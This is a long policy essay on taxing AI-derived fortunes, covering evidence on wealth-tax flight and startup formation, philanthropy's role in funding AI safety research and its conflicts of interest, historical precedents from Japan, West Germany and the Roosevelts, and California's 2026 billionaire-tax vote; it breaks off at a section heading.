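The Cato Institute (2026) argues that wealth taxes drive out investment and entrepreneurs, and recent Norwegian evidence supports this more clearly than older studies do. In 2022 Norway's new government raised the wealth tax from 0.85% to 1.1% on fortunes above 20 million kroner (about $2 million) and also increased the tax on dividends. *Curbing Tax Flight* (Blandhol, 2025) compares households worth over 100 million kroner with moderately wealthy ones whose average wealth tax rate hardly changed. The share of the richer group emigrating each year rose from 0.2% to more than 2%. About 40% of those who left owned active firms, whose revenues fell by 12.6% compared with firms whose owners stayed.

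Blandhol then built a model to estimate the long-run consequences. In the model, the reform reduces Norway's output by 1.3% and its wealth tax revenue by more than 80%, mostly because owners leave. If the government also charges departing owners 1% of their firms' market value, fewer of the most productive owners leave, and the reform increases output overall.

The rise in departures is well documented, but the long-run figures depend on people continuing to leave as they did just after a sudden reform. BNN Bloomberg's *Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025) reports that Norway's wealth tax revenue has so far risen despite the departures, to 0.6% of national income. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American founder would have to give up citizenship to escape a federal wealth tax. A state tax is much easier to escape, since the founder could move to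 a state such as Texas or Nevada.

### Would fewer people found companies?

The studies of Denmark and Norway mostly follow people who already had money, so we can't use them to estimate how many companies a wealth tax would prevent. Bjørneby and her co-authors cite a cross-country comparison by Åsa Hansson, who found that abolishing a wealth tax raised self-employment by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. However, most self-employed people are very different from technology founders.

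*Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 248,454 founders of American startups backed by venture capital. About 88% received nothing for their shares, while the most successful 1% received 79% of all the money. Azevedo and his co-authors put these odds into a model of how people choose between a job and a startup. In the model, a 2% annual wealth tax reduced the number of people who chose a startup by 7%.

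The tax discourages founders in the model because many startups rise in value for several years and then collapse. A founder would pay the tax in the good years, probably by selling shares, and would get nothing back after the collapse. Azevedo and his co-authors compare this with a tax on each year's increase in value that refunds founders when the value falls. The refunds work like insurance and raise the number of founders by 12%, even though successful founders lose more of their companies. If founders could use their losses only to reduce later tax bills, the number would fall by 38%, because a founder whose company has failed may never have another gain to tax.

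A smaller stake might also lead founders to put in less effort. In companies that go public or are acquired, a full tax on yearly gains would reduce founders' average combined stake from 36% to 27%, and a 2% wealth tax would dilute them about as much. Using an earlier estimate of how a company's value depends on its founders' stake, Azevedo and his co-authors calculate that such a reduction would make companies worth 21% less. The 7% figure leaves out this loss, though its size depends on how accurate the earlier model is.

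Investors have made much stronger claims. Azevedo and his co-authors quote Marc Andreessen as saying that a proposed tax on unrealized gains "makes startups completely implausible." The economist Philippe Aghion warned that under a French wealth tax proposal, the AI developer Mistral would have to find investors to pay its taxes instead of funding innovation. But the founders would owe the tax, not the company, and if they sold some of their own shares to pay it, Mistral would have as much money for research as before. Aghion's concern makes more sense for a young company whose investors have limited money, because whatever they spend on the founders' shares can't go toward new shares issued by the company.

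### Who pays for AI development

Founders provide little of the money that the largest AI companies spend. Anthropic, for example, gets most of its money from investors and customers, who could still provide it if the founders owed a wealth tax.

Venture capital matters more for younger companies. Alsup (2026) reports a projection that startups will receive $1 trillion in venture capital in 2026. Much of this money comes from pension funds, university endowments and other institutions that wouldn't owe a tax on personal wealth. But taxes on investors can change which companies get funded. *Tax Incentives and Venture Capital Risk-Taking* (Campello and Junqueira, 2026) examines a tax break on gains from shares in small American companies. Startups with both the tax break and venture capital failed more often but were also more likely to become worth over $1 billion, and the money moved toward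 industries with more influential patents. A wealth tax might push the richest venture investors toward safer companies, although most of the people who choose startups for venture funds are not billionaires.

Rich individuals are most important at the beginning, when a company has an unusual plan and no product. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Most billionaires could still make an investment as large as Tallinn's after paying a 10% tax, but nobody could make one alone under Robeyns's $10 million limit.

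The tax would also have little effect on the total supply of capital in its first years. American billionaires own about 4% of the country's household wealth, so a 5% annual tax on their wealth would take about 0.2% of the total each year. If the government spent all the revenue and nobody else saved more, the loss would reach roughly 2% after a decade. Albrecht's warning that investors would demand higher returns before tax is less worrying here than for a tax on all capital, because the people and institutions that own the other 96% could buy the same shares without owing the tax.

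A more serious risk is that the new owners would invest the money less well. A tax that began at $1 billion would not have applied to Musk when he made his early bets on rockets and electric cars, but it would reduce what successful founders could put into their next unlikely idea. That would be a loss if they are unusually good at choosing such ideas, which is hard to know because we hear much less about the rich people whose unlikely ideas failed.

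### A founder's reward when the tax starts at $1 billion

The tax in Azevedo and his co-authors' model has no exemption, and they note that a threshold would weaken its effects. Their data suggest how much. Among the 12% of founders who received anything, only one in a hundred received more than about $661 million. That is roughly one in 800 of all founders, and fewer still would reach $1 billion. (Some others would have fortunes that large on paper for a few years before their companies failed.)

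These rare successes make up a large part of the average reward, so the effect on founders depends on how they feel about risk. Suppose someone with $250,000 has a one in a thousand chance of making $10 billion, and a steep tax would eventually reduce that to $1 billion. The tax would cut the average payoff by 90%. But most people care much more about their first million than their thousandth. A common assumption, close to the one in Azevedo et al., is that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. On that assumption, $10 billion is about 15 doublings away and $1 billion is about 12, so the tax would take away only about a fifth of what the chance is worth to them.

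A wealth tax that starts at $1 billion would therefore probably deter few people from founding a company. The Five and Dime tax would deter more, because it starts much lower. Either tax could matter more to people who love risk or who want billions to build something enormous. Such people are rare, but they may be especially common among AI founders.

It is much harder to predict what existing billionaires would do under a tax of 5% or 10%. In Jakobsen and her co-authors' model, the taxable wealth of the very rich rises by about 1.15% for every 1% increase in their after-tax return. For an investment earning 4.4%, a 5% wealth tax makes that return negative, and the formula can't be applied. People who lose money every year by keeping it have a strong reason to spend it, give it away or leave the country. Someone worried about their power might welcome the spending, but it would be harmful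 if they also stopped running companies well. Anthropic's founders are still working despite pledging to give away most of their wealth, which suggests that keeping the money isn't their main reason to work. But they choose where their donations go, and they might feel differently about a tax.

A government could reduce the cost to startups by refunding past wealth tax to founders whose companies later fail. The refunds would provide some of the insurance against failure that an ordinary wealth tax lacks. They would do little to weaken the tax as a check on political power, because they would go to people who had already lost their fortunes.

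## Billionaire philanthropy as political influence and as funding for AI safety

A steep annual wealth tax would give billionaires a strong reason to donate money before the government could tax it. If the money went to a foundation they controlled, they would be less rich but might keep much of their influence. Philanthropists also pay for much of the independent research on AI safety, so a tax that reduced their giving could weaken scrutiny of the AI companies that made many billionaires' fortunes.

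### Giving as a form of power

The political philosopher Rob Reich (not Robert Reich, the former labor secretary) argues in his book *Just Giving* that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power that taxpayers help fund. As he explains in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, American donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income, so the subsidy rises with the donor's tax rate. In 2017, a $1,000 gift to a food bank cost someone in the 15% bracket $850 and someone in the 39% bracket $610. Charitable tax breaks cost the government more than $50 billion in 2016.

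Reich would replace the deduction with a flat credit, perhaps 25% of any gift, up to $1,000 a year. That would make the subsidy fairer, but billionaires would still have far more power than other donors. Nobody can vote out a foundation's trustees, who may be the donor and his family, whereas voters can remove a bad politician and customers can abandon a bad company. American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year and file a basic tax form, but they don't have to explain their grants and can last forever. The people who know a foundation's work best rarely criticize it, because they want the next grant.

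The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, as summarized by Open Road Media, that philanthropy gives the rich outsize influence and makes their relationships with beneficiaries paternalistic. In *Benevolent giving and the problem of paternalism* (2019), she objects to donors who act as if they were entitled to pursue their own idea of the good as far as they can. A donor who pays for a town's only good school and decides what it teaches may help every child there, but the parents lose a decision that should have been partly theirs.

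### What private donors can do that governments can't

Reich would keep foundations because they can support a risky idea for decades, while politicians avoid experiments that might fail before the next election and companies need profits. Foundations' lack of accountability is an advantage here, and the public can take over the experiments that work. Reich calls this the discovery argument, though he suspects that few foundations take such risks. Andrew Carnegie, for example, helped create more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917, usually on condition that the town contributed 10% a year, and towns later paid for the libraries themselves.

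Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) parodies Reich's charges by calling scholarly books, including his own, an "unaccountable, nontransparent, and perpetual exercise of power." The parody has a point, because influencing public life without being elected is not wrong in itself. But a book has to persuade its readers, whereas a grant can determine what its recipients work on.

AI safety is a good example of philanthropy funding work that governments later take up. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the organization now called Coefficient Giving was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Governments have since started to fund it too. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a pooled research fund of over £27 million, though AI companies and private donors are among its backers. Two American agencies offer university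 teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

Private donors also support causes that AI companies have little reason to fund. Jaan Tallinn's priorities for his Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits and off-switches for AI, and committees that could veto its development. He closely resembles the rich patron of dissent Friedman had in mind, although he also made one of the first large investments in Anthropic.

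### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates how much the main philanthropic funders give.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 11% |
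| Ten others | $97 million | $402 million | 22% |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and provided 72% of the 2025 total. These shares are rough, because Coefficient's figure for 2026 covers other catastrophic risks too, and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. They also leave out what governments and AI companies spend on safety. But Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient, and provided $29 million of the $63 million that Tallinn's fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

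Losing these donors would seriously damage AI safety research. Coefficient has promised more than $70 million over two years to a single group, Redwood Research. Another group, FAR.AI, secured over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient and Tallinn's fund among its principal supporters. Judging by Transformer's figures from March 2026, Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion. The Five and Dime tax would take nearly $1 billion a year from a fortune of that size, about as much as Coefficient plans to spend on catastrophic risks in 2026. The tax would not apply to money the couple had already put into their foundation, Good Ventures, unless it also covered foundations.

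A smaller loss of money might not reduce grants by much if the main limit is a shortage of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance but can't find enough people to vet projects.

The OpenAI Foundation has enough assets to replace Coefficient's funding many times over. According to *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (产经前哨, 2026), an AI-generated summary of the foundation's tax filing, it had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02%. The foundation has no minimum payout. A 5% rule would require it to give over $8 billion a year, more than four times what all the funders in the table combined expect to give in 2026. Most of its assets, however, are OpenAI stock and rights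 to buy more. Its giving has grown, and by late September 2026 it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programs.

Reich's complaint about secrecy applies to the foundation's safety grants. In June the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in these grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. It has been more open about other grants. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes some of the projects in a $125 million program for medical data.

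### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven founders would give away 80% of their wealth. It estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which made the promise worth roughly $21 billion. At the closing price on 30 November, the shares they kept after the listing were worth about $178 billion, so 80% came to $142 billion. Spending 5% of that each year would provide about $7 billion, nearly four times what the listed safety funders expect to give in 2026, though the founders may prefer other causes.

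Sataua reports that Anthropic's stock market filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and doesn't specify when they will give or to whom. The founders could give directly to charities, set up private foundations, or use donor-advised funds, which give donors a tax break immediately and let them recommend recipients later. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first, but he expects the founders to follow through eventually. The founders would keep their majority of the shareholder vote even if they gave the shares away.

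The pledge is separate from the Public Benefit Fund, which belongs to the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund will start with 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, and that the board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the public good, including the founders' pledges and a program that matches employees' donations.

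The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, rather than a charity. Anthropic chose this form for its flexibility and has promised not to use the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. Reich criticizes other donors, including Zuckerberg, for using such companies partly to avoid foundations' disclosure rules. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

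One possible use is direct payments to groups of people, and Anthropic gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem that may need bolder action. Such payments could help many people, but Saunders-Hastings would have reason to object if a company whose product put people out of work also decided which of them deserved help. Under Senator Sanders's bill, people would receive payments because the law entitled them to a share.

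### Donors and the groups that judge AI companies

The new money could also compromise the organizations that check AI companies' safety claims. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might conduct these reviews. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, as Fortune (2025) reports, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

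Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Her accusation is hard to assess, since funders turn down groups for many reasons. By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures donate the shares from any new investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they don't profit if those companies do well.

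Nonprofits differ in whose money they accept. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI developers. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from AI developers' employees when Transformer checked, but it organized the November statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Lacking a policy therefore doesn't show that a group is afraid to criticize AI companies.

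A subtler danger is that donors fund people who already agree with them. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this could happen. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, made AI safety a priority, so some of its members joined AI companies. They became rich and now donate to groups that evaluate those companies. This can distort the field even if nobody is corrupt, because groups that want to make AI companies safer could grow quickly while groups that want to shut them down stay small.

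Donors can also influence the tone of the debate. The organization that runs Tallinn's fund says it doesn't want to recommend money for work likely to coarsen public discussion of AI, and in October 2026 the fund withdrew its support from one researcher over public statements it found objectionable. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but in a field with so few large donors, activists have to consider how one of them will react before they criticize anyone. Even Transformer, which reported many of these conflicts, gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

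### Whether to exempt foundations

A wealth tax doesn't apply to money that a charity has already spent on malaria nets. The difficult case is money that a donor has legally given away but still directs. The table shows what would happen to $10 billion in shares over ten years if they grew at 7% a year.

| Arrangement | Left after ten years | Paid in tax | Paid in grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
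| Founder keeps the shares, 10% wealth tax | $6.9 billion | $9.1 billion | $0 |
| Exempt foundation, 5% payout | $11.8 billion | $0 | $5.8 billion |
| Exempt foundation, 10% payout | $6.9 billion | $0 | $9.1 billion |
| Exempt foundation that spends everything in 20 years | $9.8 billion | $0 | $7.4 billion |
| Foundation with 5% payout, taxed at 10% | $4.1 billion | $7.4 billion | $3.3 billion |

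With a full exemption and today's 5% payout, the founder's foundation would end up with 70% more than he could have kept for himself, even after giving almost $6 billion to causes he chose. A founder who cared more about influence than about spending on himself would have a strong reason to set one up. Taxing the foundation would prevent this, but it would also cut its grants by more than 40%.

Donors would still lose some kinds of power under an exemption. American charities can't support candidates, and limits on how much of a company a foundation may own would prevent it from buying a company like Twitter. But donors would keep their influence over research, think tanks and public opinion. A limited liability company faces neither restriction, so a legislature that wanted to limit donors' power should not exempt one merely because its owner promises to use it for good causes.

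An exempt foundation would stop growing if its payout rose to the break-even tax rate, 6.5% in this example. Reich would also limit foundations to about 100 years, but at 7% growth and a 5% payout, $10 billion would become $51 billion by then. Bill Gates has given his foundation 20 years to spend virtually all his wealth. A 20-year deadline makes more sense for AI fortunes than a 100-year one, though it could lead to waste if too few grantmakers are available to spend the money well.

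The legislature could also limit the exemption to foundations where most trustees have no ties to the donor or his company. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the OpenAI Foundation's program on AI risks. A more independent arrangement is possible. The Astralis Foundation pools money from over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. It expects to raise and spend about $100 million in 2026.

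Gates wants governments to tax billionaires and donors to give from what is left, because philanthropy is voluntary and can't serve as the safety net. "The primary responsibility of dealing with inequality will always rest with governments," he said in an interview quoted in *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option* (Pringle, 2026). His argument is about inequality rather than power, but it carries some weight because he is Reich's main example of a donor with the influence of a head of state.

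Governments could afford to replace private funding for AI safety. Less than 0.3% of the revenue that supporters expect from the Five and Dime tax would match everything the listed funders plan to give in 2026. Grants from a public research agency would also free safety groups from depending on people who own shares in AI companies. But officials are unlikely to pay for campaigns against their own AI policies, and an administration that punished Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon might punish researchers too. Public money is therefore a better substitute for donors who fund technical research than for those who fund advocacy.

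## When democracies have taxed the rich heavily

Democracies have seldom accepted tax rates as high as those that would be needed to weaken the owners of AI fortunes. When they have, it has usually been during or soon after a mass war. Some politicians have wanted to tax large fortunes to limit their owners' power, but the government that went furthest, Japan's, acted under foreign occupation.

### Mass war and the highest rates

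The best-known study of the subject is *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a book by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage. Its opening chapter, *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, describes how they collected top income and inheritance tax rates for 20 countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America, from 1800 to 2013. The rates were very low in the nineteenth century, rose dramatically in the era of the world wars and then fell again, even though governments kept growing.

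In *Taxing the Rich*, a presentation of the same research, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) estimate that mobilizing for a mass war raised a country's top income tax rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. Everyone paid more in wartime, but the increase was far larger for the rich. They cite British figures on total taxes as a share of income.

| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1941 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
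| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 90.7% |

In their account, war gave reformers a convincing compensatory argument, that the rich should pay more because the state has favored them in some other way. Governments conscripted workers but not capital, and owners profited from wartime orders. Left-wing parties called for a "conscription of wealth," and conservatives had to make concessions to stay electable. In Canada, for example, the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July.

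In peacetime, reformers mostly argued that the rich could afford to pay more. Their opponents answered that treating citizens equally meant taxing everyone at the same rate. Scheve and Stasavage find that this debate rarely led to very high taxes on the rich.

### Votes, inequality and captured governments

Top income tax rates didn't clearly rise after countries gave all men the vote, and many countries waited decades before taxing the rich heavily. Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, found much the same for inheritance taxes. Democracy may still have helped raise taxes on the rich when countries mobilized for war. In one of their models, mobilization raised the top income tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by only about one point elsewhere. The difference is smaller and less certain in a second model.

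Inequality didn't explain top tax rates any better. High inequality didn't lead to higher top rates later, though high top rates tended to precede lower inequality. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to tax AI fortunes to limit their owners' power, because fear of rule by the rich is one reason a democracy might respond to inequality with taxes. That fear dates back at least to the 1520s, when the Florentine writer Francesco Guicciardini had a speaker in a dialogue defend a progressive income tax on the grounds that too much inequality would undermine the republic.

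Scheve and Stasavage doubt that lobbying by the rich explains the general decline in top tax rates, though they accept that it protects some American tax breaks. Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden did so in 2004, even though private money plays a much smaller part in politics in both countries than in the United States.

Their own theory has weaknesses too. The evidence comes largely from two world wars that affected many countries at once, so 20 countries don't provide 20 independent tests. The United States also raised its top income tax rate from 25% to 63% in peacetime, during the Depression in 1932. The Cato Institute's review, *Taxing the Rich*, criticizes the book for never clearly defining heavy taxation and in practice using the term for top rates above 50%. More moderate taxes could have different causes.

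In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) use data on up to 18 countries and find that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If they are right, a good argument for the tax is not enough. This is the most relevant challenge to taxing AI fortunes, because their owners have far more resources than most elites did after a war.

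### What the Roosevelts asked for and got

In a speech in Kansas in August 1910, the year after he left the presidency, Theodore Roosevelt warned of "enormously wealthy and economically powerful men" whose main aim was to keep and increase their power (Roosevelt 1910, *The New Nationalism*). He accepted fortunes that were honorably earned and well used, but he thought sheer size made the biggest ones different in kind. He called for income and inheritance taxes that rose with the size of the fortune, and he expected the inheritance tax to be more effective.

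Common Dreams (2010) notes that the United States had an income tax three years after the speech and an estate tax six years after it. The speech can't have been the only cause, since in 1909 Congress had already proposed the constitutional amendment allowing the income tax. The first top rates were only 7% on income and 10% on estates, too low to threaten a great fortune. By 1918, after the country had entered the First World War, the top income tax rate was 77%.

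His distant cousin Franklin Roosevelt returned to the subject as president. In *Message to Congress on Tax Revision* (Roosevelt, 1935), he objected to "great and undesirable concentration of control in a relatively few individuals" and compared inherited economic power to the inherited political power the country's founders had rejected. He asked for a tax on very large inheritances in addition to the estate tax, higher rates on the largest incomes, and a corporate tax whose rate rose with a company's income.

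Congress gave Roosevelt part of what he asked for. It did not adopt the inheritance tax, according to *History of the U.S. Tax System*, but it raised the top estate tax rate from 60% to 70%. It also raised the top income tax rate from 63% to 79%, though only on income above $5 million a year, a bracket that reportedly contained one person, John D. Rockefeller Jr. Time's *Taxation* (1935) records a suspicion that Roosevelt was mainly trying to outmaneuver Huey Long, a Louisiana senator who wanted to cap personal fortunes.

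The Revenue Act of 1935 shows that a democracy can raise top tax rates in peacetime when its president openly objects to concentrated economic power. It is a weaker precedent for taxing AI founders, because Roosevelt distinguished the "static wealth" of heirs from the "dynamic wealth" of people building businesses and wanted his inheritance tax to fall only on static wealth.

### Japan under occupation

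Before World War II, a few families controlled much of Japanese industry through zaibatsu, conglomerates run by family holding companies. Uekusa (1977) explains in *Effects of the Deconcentration Measures in Japan* that the American-led occupation wanted to break them up, partly to make the economy more democratic. Under strong pressure from the occupation, Japan's parliament passed a one-time levy on wealth in November 1946. Rates ran from 25% on assets above ¥100,000 to 90% above ¥15 million, according to the University of Pittsburgh. One member of the Mitsui family declared ¥47 million and owed 87% of it, according to another University of Pittsburgh account.

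Moriguchi and Saez (2006), in *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886-2002*, estimate that the levy applied to 13% of households and took a third of their property on average. The richest 5,000 households lost more than 70%. O'Donovan (2021) explains in *One-off wealth taxes* that the law addressed the problem of valuing assets by letting the government buy an asset at the owner's declared value if officials thought that value was too low.

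The levy was one of several measures. Between 1946 and 1948, the authorities also removed zaibatsu directors and took the families' shares, which they sold to employees and other investors. As a result, the proportion of board seats held by the ten largest shareholders at 20 leading manufacturers fell from 23% in 1935 to zero after 1947.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall in wealth the levy caused. The average size of the very largest estates fell by a factor of 140 between 1936 and 1949, but bombing, price controls and inflation had destroyed much of that wealth. The income share of the top 1% had already fallen from 20% to 6.4% by 1945, before the occupation's reforms. Moriguchi and Saez think the reforms mattered mainly because they stopped the old concentration from returning. Average real income rose sixfold between 1955 and 1973, so breaking up the fortunes didn't prevent rapid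 growth.

Japan's rich had little chance to resist the occupation. But when American business leaders and politicians learned of these policies in 1947 and 1948, they organized to block further break-ups. This fits Dorr and Shin's finding that the rich escape such measures where they have the means to fight them.

### West Germany's 30-year levy

The war had ruined some families and left others' property intact, so in 1952 West Germany imposed an equalization levy on those who had kept their wealth, to help refugees and people who had lost their homes. Der Leuchtturm's *Equalization of Burdens Means Equalization of Wealth* (1948) had urged Germans to make those responsible for the war pay, rather than leave the cost to future generations.

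The levy took 50% of a person's net wealth above a small allowance, based on its value in June 1948. Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, calculates that people owed a total of about 60% of a year's national income. But they could pay in quarterly installments until 1979. Half of a fortune spread over 30 years is less than 2% of its original value a year, before interest, and most owners could pay that out of income. An AI founder whose shares grew by 7% a year could pay such a levy and still get steadily richer.

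*Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2022) estimates that the levy reduced the top 1%'s share of national wealth by about three percentage points, roughly as much as wartime destruction and the dismantling of factories did. That is a large effect for one tax, but the levy didn't deprive industrialists of their companies.

France also taxed wealth in 1945, and it added a separate levy on gains people had made during the war. That levy is the closest precedent for a tax on fortunes made in the AI boom.

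| | Japan, 1946 | West Germany, 1952 | France, 1945 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rates on wealth | 25% to 90% | 50% | 3% to 20% |
| Rates on wartime gains | None in this levy | None | Up to 100% |
| Time to pay | Until 1951 | 30 years | 4 years |
| Who adopted it | Parliament under occupation | Elected parliament after defeat | Provisional government after liberation |
| Amount raised | Over 10% of national income in its main year | 2.2% of national income a year in the 1950s | 3.2% of national income in total |

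Inflation of around 50% a year eroded the French payments, and Brassac believes that many people who had profited from the war escaped the levy on gains.

The economist Barry Eichengreen concluded in 1989 that such levies succeed only where a country suspends important parts of its democracy, as in Japan. O'Donovan replies that Eichengreen overlooked West Germany, where an elected parliament adopted the levy after years of public debate and most people supported it. The Allies kept some occupation powers there until 1955, but they did not impose the levy. O'Donovan's reply is convincing, though he adds that governments at the time restricted moving money abroad, which made the levies much harder to avoid.

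### Could AI supply a compensatory argument?

Scheve and Stasavage doubt that war will again lead to heavy taxes on the rich, because drones and precision weapons have made mass armies less necessary. Reformers would need a compensatory argument that works in peacetime. They would have to persuade people that the deck is stacked in favor of the rich and that "the government did the stacking." The argument would work best where the government had no choice but to treat people unequally, because otherwise the simplest remedy is to stop favoring the rich.

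Mass job loss is the most obvious candidate for an AI parallel to wartime conscription. Axios reports that Senator Warren has cited Silicon Valley's own warnings about a "permanent underclass." Widespread unemployment would be as visible as conscription, and the owners of AI companies would profit from the same change that put others out of work. But AI has not caused unemployment on that scale so far, and employers rather than governments would be dismissing the workers. The parallel would be closer if a government told people to accept job losses so that the country could stay ahead of a foreign rival. Even then, workers replaced by AI might deserve compensation as much as conscripts did but would have less bargaining power to insist on it.

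Public funding of the research behind AI fits the theory better in one respect, because the government helped create the fortunes. Franklin Roosevelt made a similar argument in 1935, when he said that vast incomes came partly from "opportunities for advantage which Government itself contributes." But taxpayers barely noticed what they paid for neural network research, so it doesn't feel like a sacrifice.

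A government rescue of AI companies would make a much stronger case for taxing the rich heavily. If share prices collapsed and threatened the banks, officials might feel obliged to protect investors at everyone else's expense. Judging by recent history, even this might not lead to very high taxes. After its banks failed in 2008, Iceland taxed large fortunes for five years, at a rate that started at 1.25%. Ireland, which did more to support its banks, taxed private pension savings instead.

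The third possibility is that AI companies expose everyone to serious risks without their consent. Like conscripts, people can't opt out, while a small group collects the profits. But people can't see a disaster that hasn't happened, and the owners would suffer in a global catastrophe too. Governments can also act more directly by making the companies reduce the risk. Someone who fears that a new model could help terrorists make a biological weapon would presumably rather stop its release than tax the founder afterward.

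Polls that ask only whether the rich should pay more can't show which of these arguments would persuade voters, because people may say yes for different reasons. A better survey would give randomly chosen groups different reasons for the same tax and compare their support. California's vote is also weak evidence, since supporters presented the tax mainly as a way to fund health care and other services.

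Scheve and Stasavage expect arguments about equal treatment to win more support for taxing the rich than appeals to inequality. Some of the very rich pay a smaller share of their income in tax than people who are merely well off, which even supporters of a flat tax should find unfair. The argument applies easily to AI founders, since the income tax misses most of their gains. But it only justifies taxing those gains at the rates other people pay, which are too low to shrink the largest fortunes.

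## Whether large fortunes can block the tax: California's 2026 vote

A reformer with a persuasive argument still has to win a vote, and the people who would owe the tax can spend heavily to stop it. For anyone who wants to tax great fortunes because they buy political power, this creates a problem of circularity:

1. If great fortunes give their owners enough power over policy to justify the tax, the owners can use that power to defeat it.
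2. If the owners can't defeat it, they have less power than its supporters claim, and the case for the tax is weaker.
3. The tax is therefore either impossible or unnecessary.

The conclusion applies only to the argument that a wealth tax would limit political power, since the tax could still be worth having for its revenue. California's November 2026 vote on a billionaire tax is the best recent test of whether the owners of large fortunes can block such a tax.

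### Wealth defense and informal power

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters gives a reason to take the first step seriously. In *Oligarchy* (2011), he defines oligarchs as people who personally control enormous wealth, and he argues that they are united by wealth defense, which means protecting their property from seizure and their income from taxes. In rich democracies the state already protects their property, so they concentrate on taxes and pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to keep them low. On this view, oligarchy and democracy can coexist because ordinary people may win on most other issues. If Winters is right, the defeats of AI-funded campaigns in the year's candidate races are weak evidence about whether the owners of AI fortunes could stop a wealth tax.

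In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain how a small group can stay powerful after losing formal control. They distinguish de jure power, which comes from institutions such as the right to vote, from de facto power, which comes from money, lobbying, bribery or force. When a reform gives citizens more de jure power, elites have more to lose, so they invest more in de facto power. In one version of their model, this extra investment fully offsets the reform. Their examples include the American South, where landowners kept control of Black workers long after the Civil War ended slavery.

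A small group is also easier to organize, because each member has so much at stake. Supporters of the California tax expected it to raise about $100 billion from roughly 200 billionaires, or $500 million each on average. The same money came to about $2,500 for each of the state's roughly 39 million residents. A typical billionaire therefore had far more reason to donate to the campaign than a typical patient.

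### Influence short of a veto

The dilemma is weaker than it looks because it depends on power being all or nothing. If owners' money cut the chance of passing a popular tax from 60% to 20%, owners would have far more say over policy than other people, but the tax would still have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five elections.

Keeping the tax would be harder. If owners also had an 80% chance of repealing it at each later election, it would be in force only about a fifth of the time. A one-time levy has an advantage because its supporters need to win only once. An annual tax might become harder to repeal as it shrank its opponents' fortunes, but at the rates in current bills that would take decades, if it happened at all.

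Influence also depends on where the decision is made. A state tax is easier to escape than a federal one, so a threat to leave that sways a governor might not sway Congress. Donors may have more influence over an obscure clause that few voters notice than over a public vote, though the opposite may be true if advertising decides the vote.

### Propositions 40 and 42

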